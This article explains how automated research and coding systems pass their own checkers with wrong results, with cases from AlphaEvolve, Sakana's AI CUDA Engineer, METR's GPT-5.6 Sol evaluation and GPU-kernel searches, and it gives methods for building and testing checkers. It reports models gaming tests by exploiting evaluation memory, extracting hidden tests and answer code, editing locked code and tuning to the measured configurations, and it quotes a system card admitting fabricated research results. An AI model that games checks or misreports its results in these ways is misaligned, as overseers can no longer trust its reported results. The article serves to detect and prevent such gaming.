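# Stopping automated research systems from passing their own checks with wrong results

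## How a research system comes to pass its checker with a wrong result

An automated research system is software that looks for new results by generating many possible answers to a research problem, testing each one automatically and keeping those that do best. An answer can be a faster computer program, a mathematical object with a rare property, a proof, a statistical model or a law that fits a set of measurements. Language models made such systems practical because they can write thousands of variations on a program, and a computer can run them all far faster than a person could read them.

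The automatic test takes the place of review by a colleague or referee. If the test passes a wrong answer, the system keeps that answer, builds further attempts on it, and may finally present it as its best result. This has happened to skilled teams in both mathematics and engineering.

### The loop

The *generator* is the part of the system that proposes answers, called *candidates*. It is usually a language model inside a search program. The *checker*, which many writers call a verifier or an evaluator, is the automatic procedure that accepts, rejects or scores candidates. The *search score* is the number that the system receives for each candidate and tries to raise.

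AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, is a good example because its users have described it in detail. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale*, applied it to 67 mathematical problems. The user supplies a few simple starting programs and a checker, which is ordinary deterministic code that runs a program and returns a numerical score. AlphaEvolve gives some of the better-scoring programs, along with any advice from the user, to a language model, which writes altered versions. The checker scores these, and the higher-scoring ones join the pool used for the next round.

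Suppose we want to find a network of 50 points with as many links as possible but no triangles or closed loops of four links. The traditional method starts from a random network and adds or removes one link at a time, keeping each change that raises the score (the number of links, less a penalty for every forbidden shape). AlphaEvolve instead changes the program that generates the network. Many good mathematical objects can be described in a short program, so searching among programs can skip many irregular candidates that come close but fall short.

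Georgiev and colleagues used AlphaEvolve in two ways. In *search mode*, the programs it evolves are search methods. Each gets a fixed time, say 100 seconds, to improve on the best object found so far, and its score is the score of the best object it finds. One slow call to the language model can therefore start a fast search through millions of objects. In *generalizer mode*, AlphaEvolve must write a program that solves the problem for any size n, and the checker scores it on a range of values of n.

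The modes differ in their *claim*, which is what a candidate should establish, as distinct from what the checker tests. In search mode, the claim is that one particular object has a particular property. Anyone can examine the object, even if the program that found it is unreadable. In generalizer mode, the claim covers infinitely many sizes, but the checker has tried only a few of them.

A *gate* is any check that a candidate must pass before people accept its claim. The checker inside the loop is one gate, and it is in the worst position because the system tests its answers against it thousands of times. Other gates can run outside the loop, after the search ends.

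### Three causes of a false accept

A *false accept* is a candidate that passes a gate although its claim is wrong. A *false reject* is a candidate that fails although its claim is right. False accepts have three main causes, and a remedy for one may not work for another.

A candidate may fit only the particular test cases. Georgiev and colleagues met a mild form of this with Nikodym sets, which are sets of points in a finite space such that every point of the space lies on a line whose other points all belong to the set. AlphaEvolve had to reproduce a complicated published construction of small Nikodym sets in code, and it was scored on the size of the resulting sets over a wide range of primes, with smaller sets being better. After a few hundred rounds it matched the construction and improved on it slightly, using small tricks that happen to work well for small primes. The smaller sets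 are valid, but they don't support a claim that the improvement holds for every prime, and the score would be the same whether or not that claim was true.

*Fingerprinting* is the extreme form, in which the candidate's behaviour depends on detecting the test configuration, so it performs well on the measured cases and badly on others. For example, a program for a graphics chip can run fast only at the input sizes that a benchmark times. The natural remedy is a *held-out case*, a test case that the user withholds from the system during the search and uses only afterwards.

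The checker may also have a defect. For example, it might compute the right answer, leave it in memory, and then run the candidate and compare its output with that answer. A candidate that just returns the stored answer will pass without computing anything. Adding held-out test cases does not prevent this, because the checker leaves the answer in memory for those too.

A checker may also work exactly as written but test something other than the claim. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark of programming problems for measuring how often language models game their tests, includes problems whose test cases contradict the problem's own text. In one kind, the text requires positive integers but the expected output contains a 0. The checker then accepts a program that prints the 0 (a false accept) and rejects one that follows the text (a false reject). The fault lies in the *specification*, the formal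 statement of what a candidate must satisfy.

These three causes overlap. Georgiev and colleagues report a "cheating phenomenon" in which AlphaEvolve exploited loopholes in the set-up. In one example, the checker tested whether a function was positive by sampling it at separate points, so a function that dipped below zero between them could pass. That failure could be classed under any of the three causes. Preventing it requires an *exact check*, one that uses integer, rational, symbolic or exhaustive computation, with no rounding and no sampling. In another example, the checker relied on answers from cheap language models. The search also drifted towards trivial solutions that scored well but were of no interest, because the score left out part of what the user wanted.

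### Why a small error rate does not stay small

A checker that rarely makes mistakes can still pass a wrong result if a system submits enough candidates. In an illustrative case, a system proposes 10,000 candidates, all wrong, and the checker has a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing each one, independently. On average, it passes 10. The chance that it passes at least one is 1 − 0.999^10,000, or about 99.995%. To bring that chance down to 5%, the checker could wrongly pass only about 1 candidate in 195,000.

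The user sees only the candidates that passed, not all 10,000. If the run also produced five right candidates and the checker passed them all, ten of the fifteen the user sees would still be wrong. Harder problems yield fewer right candidates, so a larger share of those that pass are wrong. A pass is therefore least reliable on the open problems for which people most want such systems.

All this assumes that a search finds the checker's errors at random. Real searches find them more often because they keep the best-scoring candidates, which favours whatever raises the score, right or wrong. This effect is called *selection pressure*. Suppose the first false accept appears after 1,000 candidates, the average wait, and takes the top score. If the generator then works only from that program, and half of its variations inherit the fault, about 4,500 of the remaining 9,000 candidates will be false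 accepts, compared with about 9 under random sampling. The checker's error rate on random candidates is still 1 in 1,000, but it no longer predicts how many false accepts the search will produce.

A wrong candidate often gets the top score, because a candidate that gets around the check doesn't have to work within the limits of the problem. For example, a program that skips a computation will usually beat one that performs it quickly. Search mode makes this more likely, since each evolved program can try millions of objects, and any of them could score well because of a flaw in the scoring.

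The system also learns from failures. *Feedback bits* measure how much the checker's feedback reveals about the test cases. A pass or fail carries at most one bit, while a score with many decimal places can carry more. Over thousands of rounds, the system learns roughly what the test set contains.

None of this requires an intent to cheat. A loop that changed programs at random and kept the highest-scoring ones would develop the same faults, only more slowly. Whether a language model "means" to break a rule is a fair question, but the answer does not affect whether the result is valid. The US standards institute NIST (2025) similarly holds that the validity of an AI evaluation depends on whether the solution violates the evaluator's intent, regardless of what the model intended.

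### The AI CUDA Engineer

The best-known public failure of this kind dates from February 2025, and the models involved are long out of date. Sakana AI, a Japanese start-up, announced a system called the AI CUDA Engineer. CUDA is Nvidia's platform for programming graphics processors (GPUs), and a kernel is a small program that runs on one. The system used a language model to translate operations written in PyTorch, a common machine-learning library, into kernels, then evolved the kernels for speed. The company claimed that common operations ran 10 to 100 times faster than in plain PyTorch (Halfacree, 2025, *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*).

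Outside analysts failed to confirm the speed-ups. Sakana AI then admitted, in a statement quoted by Halfacree, that the system had found "a memory exploit in the evaluation code" that let it avoid the correctness check in a number of cases. The system had also found other exploits in the benchmark's tasks. The company apologised, strengthened the checker and began revising its paper.

According to Halfacree's original article, the company had already discarded some early results before the statement because the system had reused output from an earlier PyTorch run. So the developers knew that the search exploited memory, but they still published results that depended on another instance of it.

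Sakana AI's own follow-up, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025), gives an idea of how much such faults can inflate a result. A new version of the system achieved an average speed-up of 3.13 times on 200 tasks from KernelBench, the usual benchmark for this work. Without the tasks that had exploitable flaws, the average was 1.49 times. Some kernels that passed the benchmark's check showed false speed-ups of 50 to 120 times.

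The flaws that Lange and colleagues describe come from all three causes. KernelBench tested each task on a single input configuration, so a kernel could fit that configuration alone. Some tasks had correct outputs so small that rounding error could obscure them, which made comparing outputs a weak test. Others used an inefficient PyTorch program as the baseline, so a large speed-up did not show that a kernel was fast. Lange and colleagues cite METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, which counted about 40 problematic tasks among the benchmark's 250.

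Wrong results of this sort also persist after they are corrected. More than a year after the original announcement, *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents* (2026) used Sakana AI's public archive of kernels as a comparison. The original checker's "correct" label was not enough, so for each of 59 problems the researchers took the fastest kernel labeled correct, reviewed it for gaming, and went on to the next fastest if it failed.

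### GPT-5.6 Sol

The problem persists in better models. In June, METR (2026) published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a suite of software tasks. METR reports its results as a 50% time horizon, which is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The model worked on each task without an evolutionary loop, and the suite scored what it submitted.

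METR counts as cheating any gain that comes from bugs in the test environment or from strategies the task forbids. It detected more cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had evaluated on the same agent software. Hidden tests don't guard against wrong results if the model can access them. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to extract information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted concealed source code that spelled out the expected answer.

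The treatment of these attempts decides the result:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

The highest of the three estimates is more than 23 times the lowest, though all come from the same runs of the same model. METR considers none of them a robust measurement. Discarding the doubtful attempts was not a neutral choice, because it left no data for several of the long tasks that carry the most information. It reduced *coverage*, the share of cases on which a gate gives a definite verdict instead of abstaining. A gate can avoid many errors by abstaining on the hard cases, but those tend to be the ones the user wanted settled.

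METR worked under a confidentiality agreement that gave OpenAI a right of review, but says it changed no conclusions as a result. Its conclusions are consistent with OpenAI's own system card for the model, which acknowledges instances of "cheating on tasks and fabricating research results" (quoted in Buntz, 2026, *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record*).

Cheating rates differ widely among newer models, so the choice of generator matters. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record kept by the AI security company Gray Swan, reports the share of runs in which an agent cheats, averaged over 25 scenarios. It lists 8.0% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon, a November 2026 model. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports a range from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. But the scenarios are ordinary tasks, such as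 freeing space in a shared build cache, and nothing selects among the outcomes. If the lowest rate carried over unchanged to a research loop, 10,000 candidates would still include about 80 that cheated, and the loop would keep whichever of them scored best.

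## Writing the checker and testing it before the search

A fault in a checker costs least before the search starts, because a late repair can invalidate days of computing. The work goes in this order:

1. State the claim in words, including every limit that the result must respect.
2. List the properties that any correct output must have.
3. Enforce each property in code that the generator cannot edit.
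4. Run the checker on right and wrong candidates prepared in advance.
5. Run a short search and read its best candidates.
6. Repair the checker, then repeat steps 4 and 5.
7. Start the long search.

In most of the cases below, researchers discovered that a step was missing only after a search had exploited the gap.

### From the claim to a list of properties

A language model stores intermediate results for every token (a word or piece of a word) in the prompt in its key-value cache. For long prompts, the cache can take up as much memory as the model itself. An eviction policy is a rule for choosing which tokens' entries to discard. In *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution*, Poudel, Wu and colleagues (2026) searched for better policies with OpenEvolve, an open-source system similar to AlphaEvolve. Each candidate was a short program that scored every token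 and returned the positions of those to keep. The checker measured how well a language model using the policy did on RULER, a benchmark of tasks on long texts.

In two of four runs, the best policy scored 95.6 while supposedly discarding 88% of the cache. The model scored 95.7 with no compression. The scores were suspiciously close, so Poudel and colleagues checked which tokens the two policies kept and found that both had kept all of them.

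The cause was a very small edit. The original program ended with this line:

    return np.argpartition(scores, -k)[-k:]

The first part reorders the positions so that the k best come last, and `[-k:]` cuts off everything before them. The generator had deleted `[-k:]`, so the program returned the whole list. The claim was that the policy keeps only 12% of the cache and the model still answers well. The checker tested only whether the model answers well, which is easiest to achieve by keeping the whole cache.

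Poudel and colleagues closed the gap with one line, which stops the evaluation unless the number of kept tokens equals the budget:

    assert len(kept_indices) == cache_budget

They also restored the missing `[-k:]` in both policies and retested them. The scores fell to 68.2 and 27.0. Two existing hand-designed policies scored 70.6 and 69.2 on the same test, so the search had not improved on earlier work.

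A policy could return the right number of positions but repeat some, or include positions beyond the end of the prompt. The repaired checker therefore requires exactly the budgeted number of positions, with no repeats and none out of range. A candidate that breaks any of these rules is invalid and gets no score. A penalty would be weaker, because a candidate could still raise its score by breaking a rule if the gain exceeded the penalty.

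A property can also be too strict. Some good policies, including the best one that Poudel and colleagues found, keep or drop tokens in blocks of 20, so they rarely match the token budget exactly. For these policies, the checker requires only that the list is not empty, has no repeats, stays within the prompt and has the same length for every prompt in a batch. These conditions alone would pass a policy that keeps every token. The checker therefore also needs an upper limit on the number of tokens, unless the generator cannot change the code that selects the blocks and so determines the count.

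Sometimes the missing property is mathematical. In *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic*, Bérczi (2026) used AlphaEvolve on a long-standing problem in algebraic geometry. A singularity is a point where a shape is not smooth, such as where a curve crosses itself, and geometers try to remove it with repeated operations called blow-ups. To prove that the process ends, they look for a ranking function, which assigns each stage a value that keeps falling, though Bérczi's version lets the value stall or rise for a limited number of steps. One function that AlphaEvolve found met this condition on all 71 test singularities, but its values were continuous. A continuous value can fall forever in shrinking steps, such as 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on, so the function could not be used to prove that the process ends. Bérczi then looked for a function with discrete values,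 which cannot fall forever in this way.

The search score needs the same care as the pass conditions. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, used AlphaEvolve to design probes, which are small classifiers that read a language model's internal activations and flag requests for help with cyberattacks. A probe that flags every request misses no attacks, so a score that counted only missed attacks would favour a useless probe. Kramár and colleagues scored candidates on a weighted combination of missed attacks and false alarms. But they ran the search early in the project and later settled on different weights for judging probes, so the search score is a poor guide to the final claim. They re-evaluated two of the evolved designs alongside the other methods, on test data that differed in kind from the training data, and report that AlphaEvolve found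 a probe that beat the baselines.

### Code that the generator cannot edit

A checker can't reliably enforce a property if the generator can rewrite the code that enforces it. In a later run of 1,500 rounds, Poudel and colleagues placed the function that selects tokens outside the part of the program that OpenEvolve was supposed to edit, and marked the boundary with comments. By round 1,073 the search had found a policy that scored 90.70 and used the same three signals as their best policy, which scored about 91.2. At round 1,264 a new candidate took the lead with 95.61, but the generator had deleted `[-k:]` again, this time inside the supposedly locked function. The search then dropped the genuine discovery in favour of the false one, and the researchers had to recover the genuine one from the run's records.

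The comments did not keep the generator's edits inside the marked region, because OpenEvolve's standard prompt did not mention them and the code that applied the edits did not check where they fell. Poudel and colleagues propose three repairs: about ten lines of code that reject any edit outside the marked region, a sentence in the prompt that explains the markers, and tests in the checker for outputs that have the wrong length or include everything. The first and third work whatever the generator does, but the second depends on the generator following the prompt. They also recommend a more capable model, which they expect to be more likely to follow an unenforced rule, though METR's findings on GPT-5.6 Sol are a reason not to rely on that.

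Putting the checker in a separate file is safer than putting it in a marked region, and running it on a separate machine is safer still. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) cites an exploit that scored 100% on three well-known benchmarks without solving any task. The official checkers ran their tests inside a software container that the agent or its code could modify, and accepted whatever output came back.

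AlphaEvolve keeps the checker out of the generator's reach, but candidates can still exploit it through what they return. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes candidates that raised their score by returning an unexpected type of data. A simple example is Python's special value "not a number". Python treats any claim that this value is greater than another number as false, so a checker that rejects a candidate only when its error is greater than the tolerance will pass one whose error is "not a number". The list of properties to check should therefore start with basic ones: the right type, the right shape and finite numbers.

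In Bérczi's first few runs, some candidates used an input that revealed how much time had passed. Each blow-up adds a component called an exceptional divisor to the shape, and the simulator's state included the number created so far. A ranking function can use that number as a clock and fall steadily without measuring the singularity. Bérczi restricted the input to a fixed set of measurements of the current state and added a test that identical inputs give identical outputs. This test catches hidden memory and randomness. It would not catch a function that reads a step count from its input, because the same count always gives the same output, so the input also has to exclude the step count.

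### Testing the checker on answers of known status

To find out what a checker accepts, it is better to run it on candidates independently known to be right or wrong than to read its code. Zhang and colleagues use four kinds of candidate, and the last column of the table shows how each applies to cache eviction.

| Candidate | How to make it | Correct verdict | Cache-eviction example |
|---|---|---|---|
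| Reference | Take a trusted solution | Accept | An established policy |
| No-op | Do nothing | Reject | Keep every token |
| Near-miss | Remove one step from the reference, or shift one value slightly | Reject | Keep one token too many, or list one twice |
| Equivalent | Change the reference in a harmless way | Accept | Return the same tokens in a different order |

The no-op takes a minute to write, and it would have exposed the fault in the cache-eviction checker before the first run.

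Veritas is a system in which a language model writes checkers. To measure how good those checkers were, Zhang and colleagues first had to find out which official benchmark checkers they could trust. They set five conditions, which they call gates. Here the gates apply to the checker and its test candidates, not to search results.

First, the checker must accept the reference solution. On Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, the reference solutions failed their own tests on 22 of 66 tasks in the researchers' environment and got no verdict on 10 more. Second, the test candidates must include some that the checker accepts and some that it rejects, which rules out a checker that always gives the same answer. Third, if someone deletes one of the checker's tests, at least one candidate must expose the deletion. The share of such planted faults that a test suite exposes is called its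 mutation score. Fourth, a person must examine every verdict that contradicts the expected one. Fifth, three repeated runs must agree.

The fourth condition matters because damaging a right answer does not always make it wrong. Zhang and colleagues made 133 altered versions of reference results on Terminal-Bench by cutting scripts short or corrupting output files. The official tests accepted 44 of them. On examination, 34 of the 44 still met every requirement of the task, and the other 10 were false accepts. Counting all 44 as false accepts would have overstated the number more than fourfold.

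Zhang and colleagues ran all five conditions on two benchmarks and three of the five on two others. Many official checkers did badly. On τ²-bench, which simulates customer service at an airline and a bank, the checkers for only 89 of 146 tasks separated right from wrong candidates perfectly. For another 33 tasks, the checker rejected the candidate that did nothing but caught only about half of the near-misses on average. For the remaining 24, doing nothing passed the main test because the correct response left the database unchanged.

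A separate audit of 82 tasks from Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of professional and scientific work, confirmed faults in the checkers for 27. One checker for a survival analysis searched the analysis script for five text patterns but never ran it, so it passed a solution that had replaced the survival times with random numbers. Another, for a study of gene activity, calculated precision over the truly affected genes only, so wrongly naming other genes did not lower the score.

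The laziest program that might pass is also worth writing, because standard near-misses stay close to the reference. Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines*, built a benchmark in which language models write engineering software from a specification. One task was to write a program that simulates fluid flow. Such a program normally divides space into a grid and solves equations on it, but Liu and colleagues found a 134-line program with no grid. It evaluated formulas for the correct answers, which were in the specification, and reported a fixed value of zero for the divergence, a measure of how far the simulated flow creates or destroys fluid. After they renamed one output field and left the numerical code unchanged, the program passed every test in the hidden checker, including three labelled "exact".

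The divergence test compared numbers exactly, but the candidate supplied the divergence value. Liu and colleagues conclude that a checker should recompute any such quantity from the candidate's output. They had done this in a chip-layout task, where the checker measures the total wire length from the layout and compares it with the reported figure. In the fluid task, recomputing the divergence would probably not have been enough, because the formulas describe a correct flow and should still pass the test. The checker also needed flows whose solutions the specification did not reveal.

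The three strongest models had written real solvers for this task, but their scores were not evidence of that, because a program without a solver could earn the same scores. Liu and colleagues withdrew a claim they had based on the exact tests.

Their other confirmed false accept came from a percentage threshold. Three criteria required a candidate to pass at least 90% of cases. With 13 circuit designs, 90% is 11.7, so 12 passes earned full marks, and the checker accepted a circuit that a formal tool had proved wrong on the thirteenth. A percentage threshold suits measurements that vary, but it has to be 100% when one failure disproves the claim.

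### Checkers that reject right answers

Of the 28 checker defects that Liu and colleagues recorded in that audit, 24 rejected correct work and only 2 accepted incorrect work. They had first blamed the model in 27 of the 28 cases.

A false reject can discard the discovery the search was meant to find. It also distorts the search, which then develops whatever the faulty checker accepts. Three of the methods that Liu and colleagues used to find false rejects would work for most checkers.

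An *achievability probe* solves every test case by the method the specification prescribes and records the error, to show whether that method can meet the checker's tolerances. Running the reference program through the checker does not show this, because the two may share an assumption. When the researchers first used the probe, they found four tolerances that the prescribed methods could not meet, and they deleted one test case as a result.

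Agreement among failed candidates is another clue that the reference may be wrong. Three models produced foreign-currency figures that matched each other to the last bit but differed from the reference. The reference included a scale factor that the specification never defined. Agreement is only a reason to investigate, though. On a geometry task, four candidates gave the same area for a shape whose outline crossed itself, but the reference gave a different area and was correct. The reference program had repaired the outline before measuring it, and the grading code had not.

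Finally, a person should work out some expected answers by hand. If the expected answers all come from the reference program, testing that program against them can't reveal its errors. An error in the timing of an industrial controller went unnoticed for this reason until three models produced identical logs that ran one cycle ahead of the reference.

Zhang and colleagues found that official benchmark checkers were more often too lenient than too strict, so the ratio of 24 to 2 does not mean that checkers are usually too strict. Of 158 suspected faults in Agents' Last Exam that survived a second review, 91 made the checker too lenient and 29 made it too strict. The most likely explanation is that the two teams looked in different places. When a strong model fails a task, someone investigates and finds the false rejects. A false accept looks like a success, so it usually goes unnoticed until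 someone deliberately builds a wrong candidate, as Zhang and colleagues did.

The checkers that language models wrote for Zhang and colleagues erred mainly by rejecting correct work. On Terminal-Bench, those from Veritas rejected 97% of the no-ops but accepted only 45% of the reference solutions. Anyone who has a model draft the checker should therefore test it on several correct answers as well as on wrong ones.

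### A short search, and a look at what wins

Prepared candidates test the checker for faults that someone has imagined. A short search can find others because it applies the same selection pressure as the long one with much less computation. Bäuerle and colleagues built a preliminary test into an interface for AlphaEvolve, which they studied with 11 mathematicians who created more than 2,300 experiments over three months. A full experiment can take thousands of calls to a language model over several days. Before launching one, the user runs the program and the checker in an isolated test environment and inspects the scores and pictures of the output. This test doesn't run a search, but it catches common mistakes in the specification. In internal tests, users' descriptions of their problems were sometimes wrong at first, and so were the set-ups that an AI assistant generated from them. Specialists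 who worked with the system before the study spent months discovering which constraints they had left unstated.

The interface also includes a critique agent, a language model that scans the set-up for known ways of gaming a score. Such a scan costs little to run, and the audit of Agents' Last Exam gives some idea of how reliable it is. In that audit, one language model read each checker's code and reported 723 suspected faults in total. A second model tried to refute them, and 158 survived. The researchers then built and ran counterexamples for 70 of these, which confirmed 36 faults and refuted 2. Most of the rest were inconclusive because the reference solution did not get full marks either. A critique agent is useful for suggesting wrong candidates, but they still need to be run through the checker.

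Checking the top-scoring candidates means looking at what they produce as well as at their scores. Wrong results are easier to spot when the best possible score is known. Poudel and colleagues became suspicious because no policy that discards most of the cache should match a model that discards nothing. Bérczi recorded how the ranking value changed at each step, how long it stalled and how often it rose, which made it possible to tell when a perfect score came from weak test cases or a scoring fault. When a function passed too easily, Bérczi added harder cases. The project took about eleven runs of three hours to two days each, and redesigning the scoring, test cases and input measurements took more time than anything else.

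After a repair, Liu and colleagues rescore old runs if only the checker has changed, and repeat the runs if information was added to the specification, because the earlier candidates were produced without it. Each exploit should also be added to the prepared wrong candidates, so that tests will catch any later change to the checker that would accept it again.

A checker can pass all these tests and still accept a wrong result, because the prepared tests cover only the wrong candidates that someone thought to build, and a short search adds only those it happens to reach. Zhang and colleagues call their conditions necessary but not sufficient for this reason. Bérczi had the same problem with the test cases. AlphaEvolve found a discrete ranking function that passed all 71, and Bérczi formed a conjecture about it but then found a counterexample. The next set had 100 cases, including the counterexamples,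 and AlphaEvolve found a new function that passes them all. It is still a conjecture that this function works for singularities outside that set.

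## Holding out test cases that the search never sees

A held-out gate tests whether a candidate passes a case the search never saw. When the search stops, the user runs the final candidate once on that case. If it does much worse there, part of its search score came from fitting the measured cases. Adding more cases to the checker, as Bérczi did, doesn't show whether a candidate would pass a new one, because the search then adapts to the added cases too.

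The gate works only if the generator learns nothing about the held-out case, which is also why the user runs the gate only once. A user who sees a bad result, changes the set-up and searches again has started using the held-out case to select candidates.

### An experiment with 22 GPU tasks

The most detailed evidence on this gate comes from two papers by Víctor Gallego of Komorebi AI Technologies. *Metal-Sci* (Gallego, 2026) set ten tasks from scientific computing, such as simulating the flow of heat. *Gaming Without an Attacker* (Gallego, 2026) added twelve tasks from cryptography and examined every failure in both sets. In each task, a language model tries to speed up a working kernel written in Metal, Apple's language for programming graphics chips.

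Each test case in these tasks is a *configuration*, which specifies a problem size, any mathematical settings, and a kind of input data. The search uses three configurations per task, and a fourth is held out. In the heat-flow simulation, for example, the search measures kernels on square grids with sides of 256, 512 and 1,024 points, and the held-out grid has sides of 768 points.

Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 worked on the tasks separately. Each ran in a simple search loop that holds one incumbent, the best kernel so far. In each round, the model gets the task description, the incumbent, its own last attempt, and the speed and correctness of both kernels on each of the three measured configurations. It then writes one challenger, which replaces the incumbent only if its search score is higher.

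Gallego uses two scores:

- The *search score* starts from the kernel's speed on each measured configuration, divided by the highest speed the chip could sustain on that task. The score is the geometric mean of the three fractions (the cube root of their product), or zero if any output is wrong.
- The *held-out score* is the same fraction for the held-out configuration alone, or zero if the output is wrong.

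A speed-up is a score divided by the starting kernel's score, so 2 means twice as fast as the start. Gallego counts a run as a win if its search speed-up is at least 1.05. The win transfers if the held-out speed-up is also at least 1.05.

No prompt included an instruction to exploit the tests, and the cryptography prompts included one to treat sizes and other settings as values that could change from run to run. But a kernel receives those values when it runs, so it can fingerprint the configuration by checking them in a single `if` statement.

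Of the 65 runs that finished, 53 were wins, and 16 of those (30%) failed to transfer: 9 of 32 in cryptography and 7 of 21 in scientific computing. The other 37 passed, some by a wide margin, so the held-out cases were not unreasonably hard. In one cryptographic task, GPT-5.5 wrote a kernel that was 46 times faster in the search and 27 times faster on the held-out configuration, which used a different number system. In another, Opus 4.7 achieved 2.70 in the search and 2.71 on a different elliptic curve, because its kernel reads the curve's modulus from the input and runs the same code for any curve.

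### How the wins failed

A code audit found the cause of each failure. The table gives one example of each cause and lists the four winners that passed because the task description had disclosed the held-out case.

| Cause | Wins affected | Example | Search speed-up | Held-out speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code tuned for the measured case | 9 failed | Opus 4.7, sumcheck | 8.14 | 0.90 |
| Wrong answer on an untested branch | 2 failed | Opus 4.7, random sampling | 10.6 | wrong output |
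| Strategy fitted to the test data | 3 failed | Gemini 3.1 Pro, bucket sums | 6.87 | 1.02 |
| No room to improve (benign) | 2 failed | Gemini 3.1 Pro, number-theoretic transform | 1.40 | 1.01 |
| Held-out case disclosed and coded for | 4 passed | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Keccak hashing | 10.4 | 15.7 |

Sumcheck is a cryptographic protocol for verifying a long sum. The kernel computes one round of it, multiplying together numbers from d tables. All three configurations measured during the search had d = 2, and the held-out one had d = 3. In the fourth round of the search, Opus 4.7 added a branch for what it called "the benchmark case", which begins `if (d == 2u)` and uses three multiplications and no loop. Any other value of d goes to a general branch, and speeding that up would not have improved the search's measurements. The kernel was more than eight times faster in the search but 10% slower than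 the starting kernel on the held-out configuration.

GPT-5.5's kernel for a three-dimensional Fourier transform, which breaks a signal into frequencies, lost far more speed. GPT-5.5 wrote fast routines for the three cube sizes measured during the search, with sides of 32, 64 and 128. For any other size, the kernel used the direct textbook formula, which at the held-out size of 256 takes about 32 times as much arithmetic as the starting kernel. The speed-up was 2.95 in the search but 0.23 at the held-out size, where the new kernel took more than four times as long as the one it replaced.

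A kernel can favour the measured configurations without any code that tests for them, so a reader looking for suspicious conditions would find none. In a task on a special kind of binary multiplication, Opus 4.7 rewrote a shared routine to use a small lookup table. The measured configurations needed three copies of the routine per thread, which fit in the chip's fastest memory, and the kernel ran 2.10 times as fast as the starting version. The held-out configuration needed fifteen copies, which did not fit, and the kernel ran only 0.34 times as fast as the starting version. The mode that the held-out configuration used did not appear in the model's reasoning in any of the ten rounds.

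The nine tuned kernels still produced correct output, but two other kernels returned wrong answers. One was for Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a method of drawing random samples from a distribution with many dimensions. Opus 4.7 wrote separate versions for the measured sizes of 8, 16 and 32 dimensions and sent every other size to the 32-dimension version. On the held-out size of 24 dimensions, the kernel processed 32 entries where only 24 existed, and the covariance of the samples was about ten standard deviations off target. The kernel had passed every check during the search, with a recorded 10.6-fold speed-up.

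The other wrong kernel, by Gemini 3.1 Pro, contained a branch for a second number system that the measured configurations never used. One constant in it was off by about 5 parts in 9 billion. GPT-5.5's kernel, which was 27 times faster on the held-out configuration, had the same branch with the right constant. Neither branch ran during the search, so the constant did not affect either kernel's search score.

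A strategy can also depend on the statistics of the test data. One task sorts points on an elliptic curve into buckets and adds up each bucket. A random number decides where each point goes, and in the measured data these numbers were uniform, so the points spread evenly. Gemini 3.1 Pro assigned each bucket to one processing lane. The held-out data followed a Zipf distribution, in which a few values are very common, and about 38% of the points went to a single bucket. That bucket's lane had to add them one after another, so the speed-up fell from 6.87 to 1.02. Opus 4.7 used a different data structure that also relied on an even spread. Its speed-up fell from 8.36 to 1.18, which still counts as a transfer.

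The scoring rule can encourage this kind of fit. In a simulation of magnetic spins on a grid, Opus 4.7 found a kernel that was 4% slower than the starting kernel on the two larger measured grids. It still won with a search speed-up of 1.13, which implies it was about 1.57 times as fast on the smallest grid. A geometric mean rewards relative gains wherever they are easiest to make, in this case on a grid size that few users would care about. A user who needs every size to improve could require that the kernel not be slower on any measured size.

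Searches for other kinds of programs have the same weakness. Researchers have used language models to evolve rules for bin packing, the problem of fitting items into as few containers as possible. *Beyond the Hype* (2025) points out that the developers of one such system tested its rules on only 30 problems, all with item sizes from a single family of distributions. *An In-depth Study of LLM Contributions to the Bin Packing Problem* (2025) cites benchmarking work in which many of the evolved rules did poorly outside a narrow group of problems.

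### What the 30% includes and leaves out

Two of the sixteen failures involved no fault in the kernel. In a number-theoretic transform, a relative of the Fourier transform that uses whole numbers, Gemini 3.1 Pro achieved a real speed-up of 1.40 by reducing arithmetic on small inputs. The held-out input was so large that memory speed limited every kernel, including the starting one, so reducing arithmetic made no difference. The other was a wave simulation in which the starting kernel and the winner both ran at 97% of the chip's limit. A held-out case can't confirm an improvement if the starting program has no room to improve on that case.

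A larger error makes the 30% too low. Three of the twelve cryptography task descriptions disclosed the held-out configuration by mistake. One named the hash function SHAKE128 and listed its settings, and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote a branch for exactly those settings, with the comment "SHAKE128 Fast Path", which the held-out test then timed. Four winners passed in this way, and the 30% counts all four as successful transfers. Leaving out the two benign failures and adding these four gives 18 of 53, or 34%. That figure estimates how often a win either depended on the tested configurations or passed a test that could not show whether it did.

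Neither percentage is precise. Gallego used one chip, an Apple M1 Pro, and made one run for each task-model pair. Most runs had 10 to 15 rounds, far fewer than a large search would use. Treating the 53 wins as independent gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 20% to 44% for the 30% figure. Newer models may behave differently, and both sets of tasks involve GPU kernels, where it is unusually easy for a program to read its own test configuration.

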